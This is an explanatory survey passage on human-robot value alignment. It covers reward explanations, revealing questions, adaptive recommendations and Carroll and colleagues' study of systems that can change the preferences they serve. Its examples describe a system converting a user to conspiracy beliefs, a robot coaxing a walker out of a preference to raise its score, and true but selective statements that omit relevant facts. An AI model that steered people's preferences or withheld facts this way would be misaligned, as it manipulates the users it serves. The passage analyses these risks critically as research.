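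Sanneman and Shah expected descriptions of features to work better in simple tasks and demonstrations to work better in complex ones. They set out to compare the techniques in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*. According to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), they also used factor analysis to study how well a robot's reward function matches people's goals, and found two factors, "feature alignment" and "policy alignment".

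In the cliff example, a walker who reads that the robot counts −1 for a step and −100 for a fall may find nothing wrong with either number. They would notice that something is missing only when they saw the robot set off past the nests. But a demonstration alone doesn't show whether the robot's model leaves out the birds or its reward gives them no weight.

### Questions that show what the robot knows

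A robot's questions also give people an impression of what it has learned, and the impression can be wrong. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low route that stacks the dishes with a high route that doesn't. A person who sees this will think the robot hasn't learned where the dishes go.

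Their method assumes that people expect a robot's questions to resemble its knowledge. The robot summarises what it has learned as the average of each feature in the behaviour it would now choose, along with how much that feature varies. The model of the person is then

P(question | knowledge) ∝ exp(−distance²)

where the distance is between that summary and the same summary of the motions in the question. In one of their examples, the robot is certain that the stacking distance should be 0, and expects a height of 0.5, give or take 0.3. A question whose two motions both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches exactly. If the higher motion misses the stack by 1, the squared distance is 0.5, so the person would find the first question about 1.6 times as likely from this robot.

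The robot chooses the question with the highest value of

information gained + λ × person's belief in what the robot has really learned

where λ sets how much the robot cares about being understood. As the robot learns, the first term shrinks towards zero, so its questions increasingly serve only to show what it knows. An engineer would have to decide when that stops being worth the person's time.

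In an online survey, 50 people watched questions chosen only to be revealing, and they correctly identified what the robot was unsure about (p < 0.001). Habibian and colleagues then had ten people teach a real robot arm twice, once with questions chosen only to be informative and once with questions chosen to be both informative and revealing. People rated the learned behaviour about equally (p = 0.233) but found the second kind of question easier to answer and more revealing.

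In a harder test with a second group of ten people, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After the combined questions, people could tell that it had learned the other two preferences but not this one. After the informative questions, they were unsure about all three. In another task, the robot was typically ready after two to four questions. People who got the combined questions stopped teaching after about six, while those who got the informative ones answered all twelve and never felt ready to let it work alone.

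The groups were small, but the result suggests that a question can inform both the person and the robot. The person could only choose one of the two motions or say "I don't know", so they could not give a reason outside the robot's list of features. Asking about features the person may have neglected, as Merker and colleagues do, has the same limitation.

### When both sides learn

Yuan and colleagues (2022) studied a task in which the human and the robot learn about each other at the same time. According to *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), the person tracks what the robot believes about the true reward function and chooses corrections accordingly. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that the team measured how well people's estimates matched the robot's values and how well the robot's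 values matched the true ones. The results gave evidence of learning in both directions.

That design gives the human and the robot a true reward function to converge on. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* instead gives each of them a separate reward function, neither of which is the true one. The robot recommends actions, and the person accepts or rejects them. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* compares three robots in this kind of task. The first assumes that the person shares its reward function, the second learns the person's but still pursues its own, and the third learns the person's and adopts it.

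In simulations reported in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, 2024), a mismatch in values affected trust when the task was risky overall. In a study with people, adapting during the task improved trust and perceived performance when the robot began without a good estimate of the person's values. A robot that already has a good estimate may therefore gain little by adapting further. Trust isn't evidence that the robot was right to adapt, since a person may trust a robot that shares their mistake.

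Recent work still treats people's actions as signs of what they want. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people assemble pizzas while a robot passed them ingredients. The robot learned from their actions and from buttons they could press to judge its own. Combining the two kinds of feedback improved its estimates of their preferences in simulation, with a similar trend among real users. The buttons make it easy to object, but if someone avoids an ingredient because they wrongly think it has spoiled, they would look to the robot like someone who dislikes it.

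### "I know, and I still want this"

A walker who hates the drop needs a way to tell the robot that they understand its explanation but still want to go inland. Only some of the methods can take that answer into account.

| Method | How the person can reply | Can the robot record a preference? |
|---|---|---|
| RARE | By continuing to act as before | No |
| Model reconciliation, Chakraborti and colleagues | By negotiating afterwards | Not within the algorithm |
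| *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* | By adding a constraint to the plan | As a constraint |
| Reward explanations, Sanneman and Shah | By correcting the robot's reward | Yes |
| Revealing questions, Habibian and colleagues | By choosing a motion | Yes, if it has the right feature |
| Adaptive recommendations, *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* | By rejecting advice | Yes |

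The methods that can record that a person still wants something mostly assume that the person already knows the relevant facts. They would treat a walker who wrongly fears a fall the same as one who hates the drop, unless the robot first stated the actual risk of falling and then invited a correction.

### Can an explanation change what someone wants?

All this assumes that an explanation changes the person's beliefs but not their preferences. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when a system can change the reward function it is supposed to serve.

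In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob values the first one at −100 points, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at 100. If the system scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, converting him produces a net gain from the third step onwards, even though the original Bob would have objected throughout.

The same could happen at the cliff. Suppose a walker knows that the ground is stable but dislikes the edge by 10 points, and a robot could reduce this dislike to 3 points with encouragement that lowers the total reward by 10 points. The short route would then be worth −7 to the walker, against −8 for the inland one. A robot that plans for 5 trips will leave the walker alone, but one that plans for 50 will encourage the walker and gain 40 points overall. By the walker's original standards, each of those 50 trips is 6 points worse than going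 inland.

Shortening the robot's horizon would prevent this case, but Carroll and colleagues show that it can encourage others. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately but loses the reader's trust later.

Scoring everything by the person's original wishes isn't safe either. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that scored outcomes by his original wish would push him into that life and keep him there. They compare eight possible objectives and find that each can either lead to undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

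Their examples are small models with invented rewards, so they don't show how often a real robot would change people's tastes. A robot also has an incentive to change them only if it is able to. RARE can only fill in templates about parts of its reward function, so it has little room to make a drop sound appealing. A robot that could say anything, and whose score rose whenever people followed its route, would have both the ability and the incentive to change their tastes.

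### Stating facts and steering people

A defender of coaching could reply that telling someone a fact they can check is different from steering them. The walker can test the robot's claim by stamping on the ground or asking a neighbour. Carroll and colleagues partly agree. They think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but add that separating the two requires a judgment about values.

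One of their own standards shows why beliefs need to be separated from the reward function. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have. If beliefs count as part of the reward function, a walker who expects a 10% chance of a fall currently values the short route at −14, so the standard forbids the robot to tell them the truth and send them that way. If the robot instead applies the correct facts to the walker's preferences before and after the explanation, the short route is worth −4 in both cases and the explanation meets the standard. Talking the walker out of their dislike of the drop still fails, because they lose 6 points a trip according to their original preferences.

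So the reply holds for a single, relevant, true statement, but it is weaker when the robot chooses which truths to tell. Suppose the walker also cares about birds, at 10 points per disturbance, but hasn't heard about the nests. A robot that knows about them but gives them no weight can say that the ground is stable without mentioning the nests, and the walker will take the edge. The robot's statement is true and checkable, but the walker would have stayed inland if they had known about the nests.

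The idea of a monotonic explanation suggests a stricter test. The explanation should still convince the person, by their own weights, after they have heard every other relevant fact the robot knows. The robot's statement about the ground fails this test, and so do SPEAR's overstatements about which parts of a hallway are on fire. But an explanation can pass the test and still leave out nests that the robot doesn't know about.

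Robots will often have several explanations to choose from. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that the smallest explanation isn't always unique, and that people value formally equivalent explanations differently. A designer could therefore choose the most persuasive one without making it less true.

Luebbers (2024), in *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, provides evidence that the justifications people trust most are not always the ones that persuade them to comply. In a simulated treasure hunt, drones recommended where a person should search and justified sudden changes of route. Some justifications described the environment, such as the chances of finding a target in different places, and others described the recommended policy. People rated the environment justifications as the most trustworthy,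 helpful and interpretable, but they complied most often when given the policy justifications.

A designer who measured success by compliance would therefore choose the kind that people trusted less. That may be reasonable when the drones know much more than the searcher. Luebbers openly aims to "nudge" people in ways that help the team, and suggests nudging them to think harder when the robot's confidence is low. Luebbers leaves it to future work to develop ways for the person to answer back.

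Even an honest explanation can eventually change a person's preferences. A walker who learns that the ground is stable may try the edge, use it for a month and stop minding the drop. Carroll and colleagues would call this influence, since it wouldn't have happened without the robot, but they accept that some influence is good and may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapist. The walker might welcome or resent the change. Carroll and colleagues' model has no direct way to represent what people want their own preferences to become, though they suggest adding one. The robot could ask the walker beforehand whether they would like to get used to the drop.
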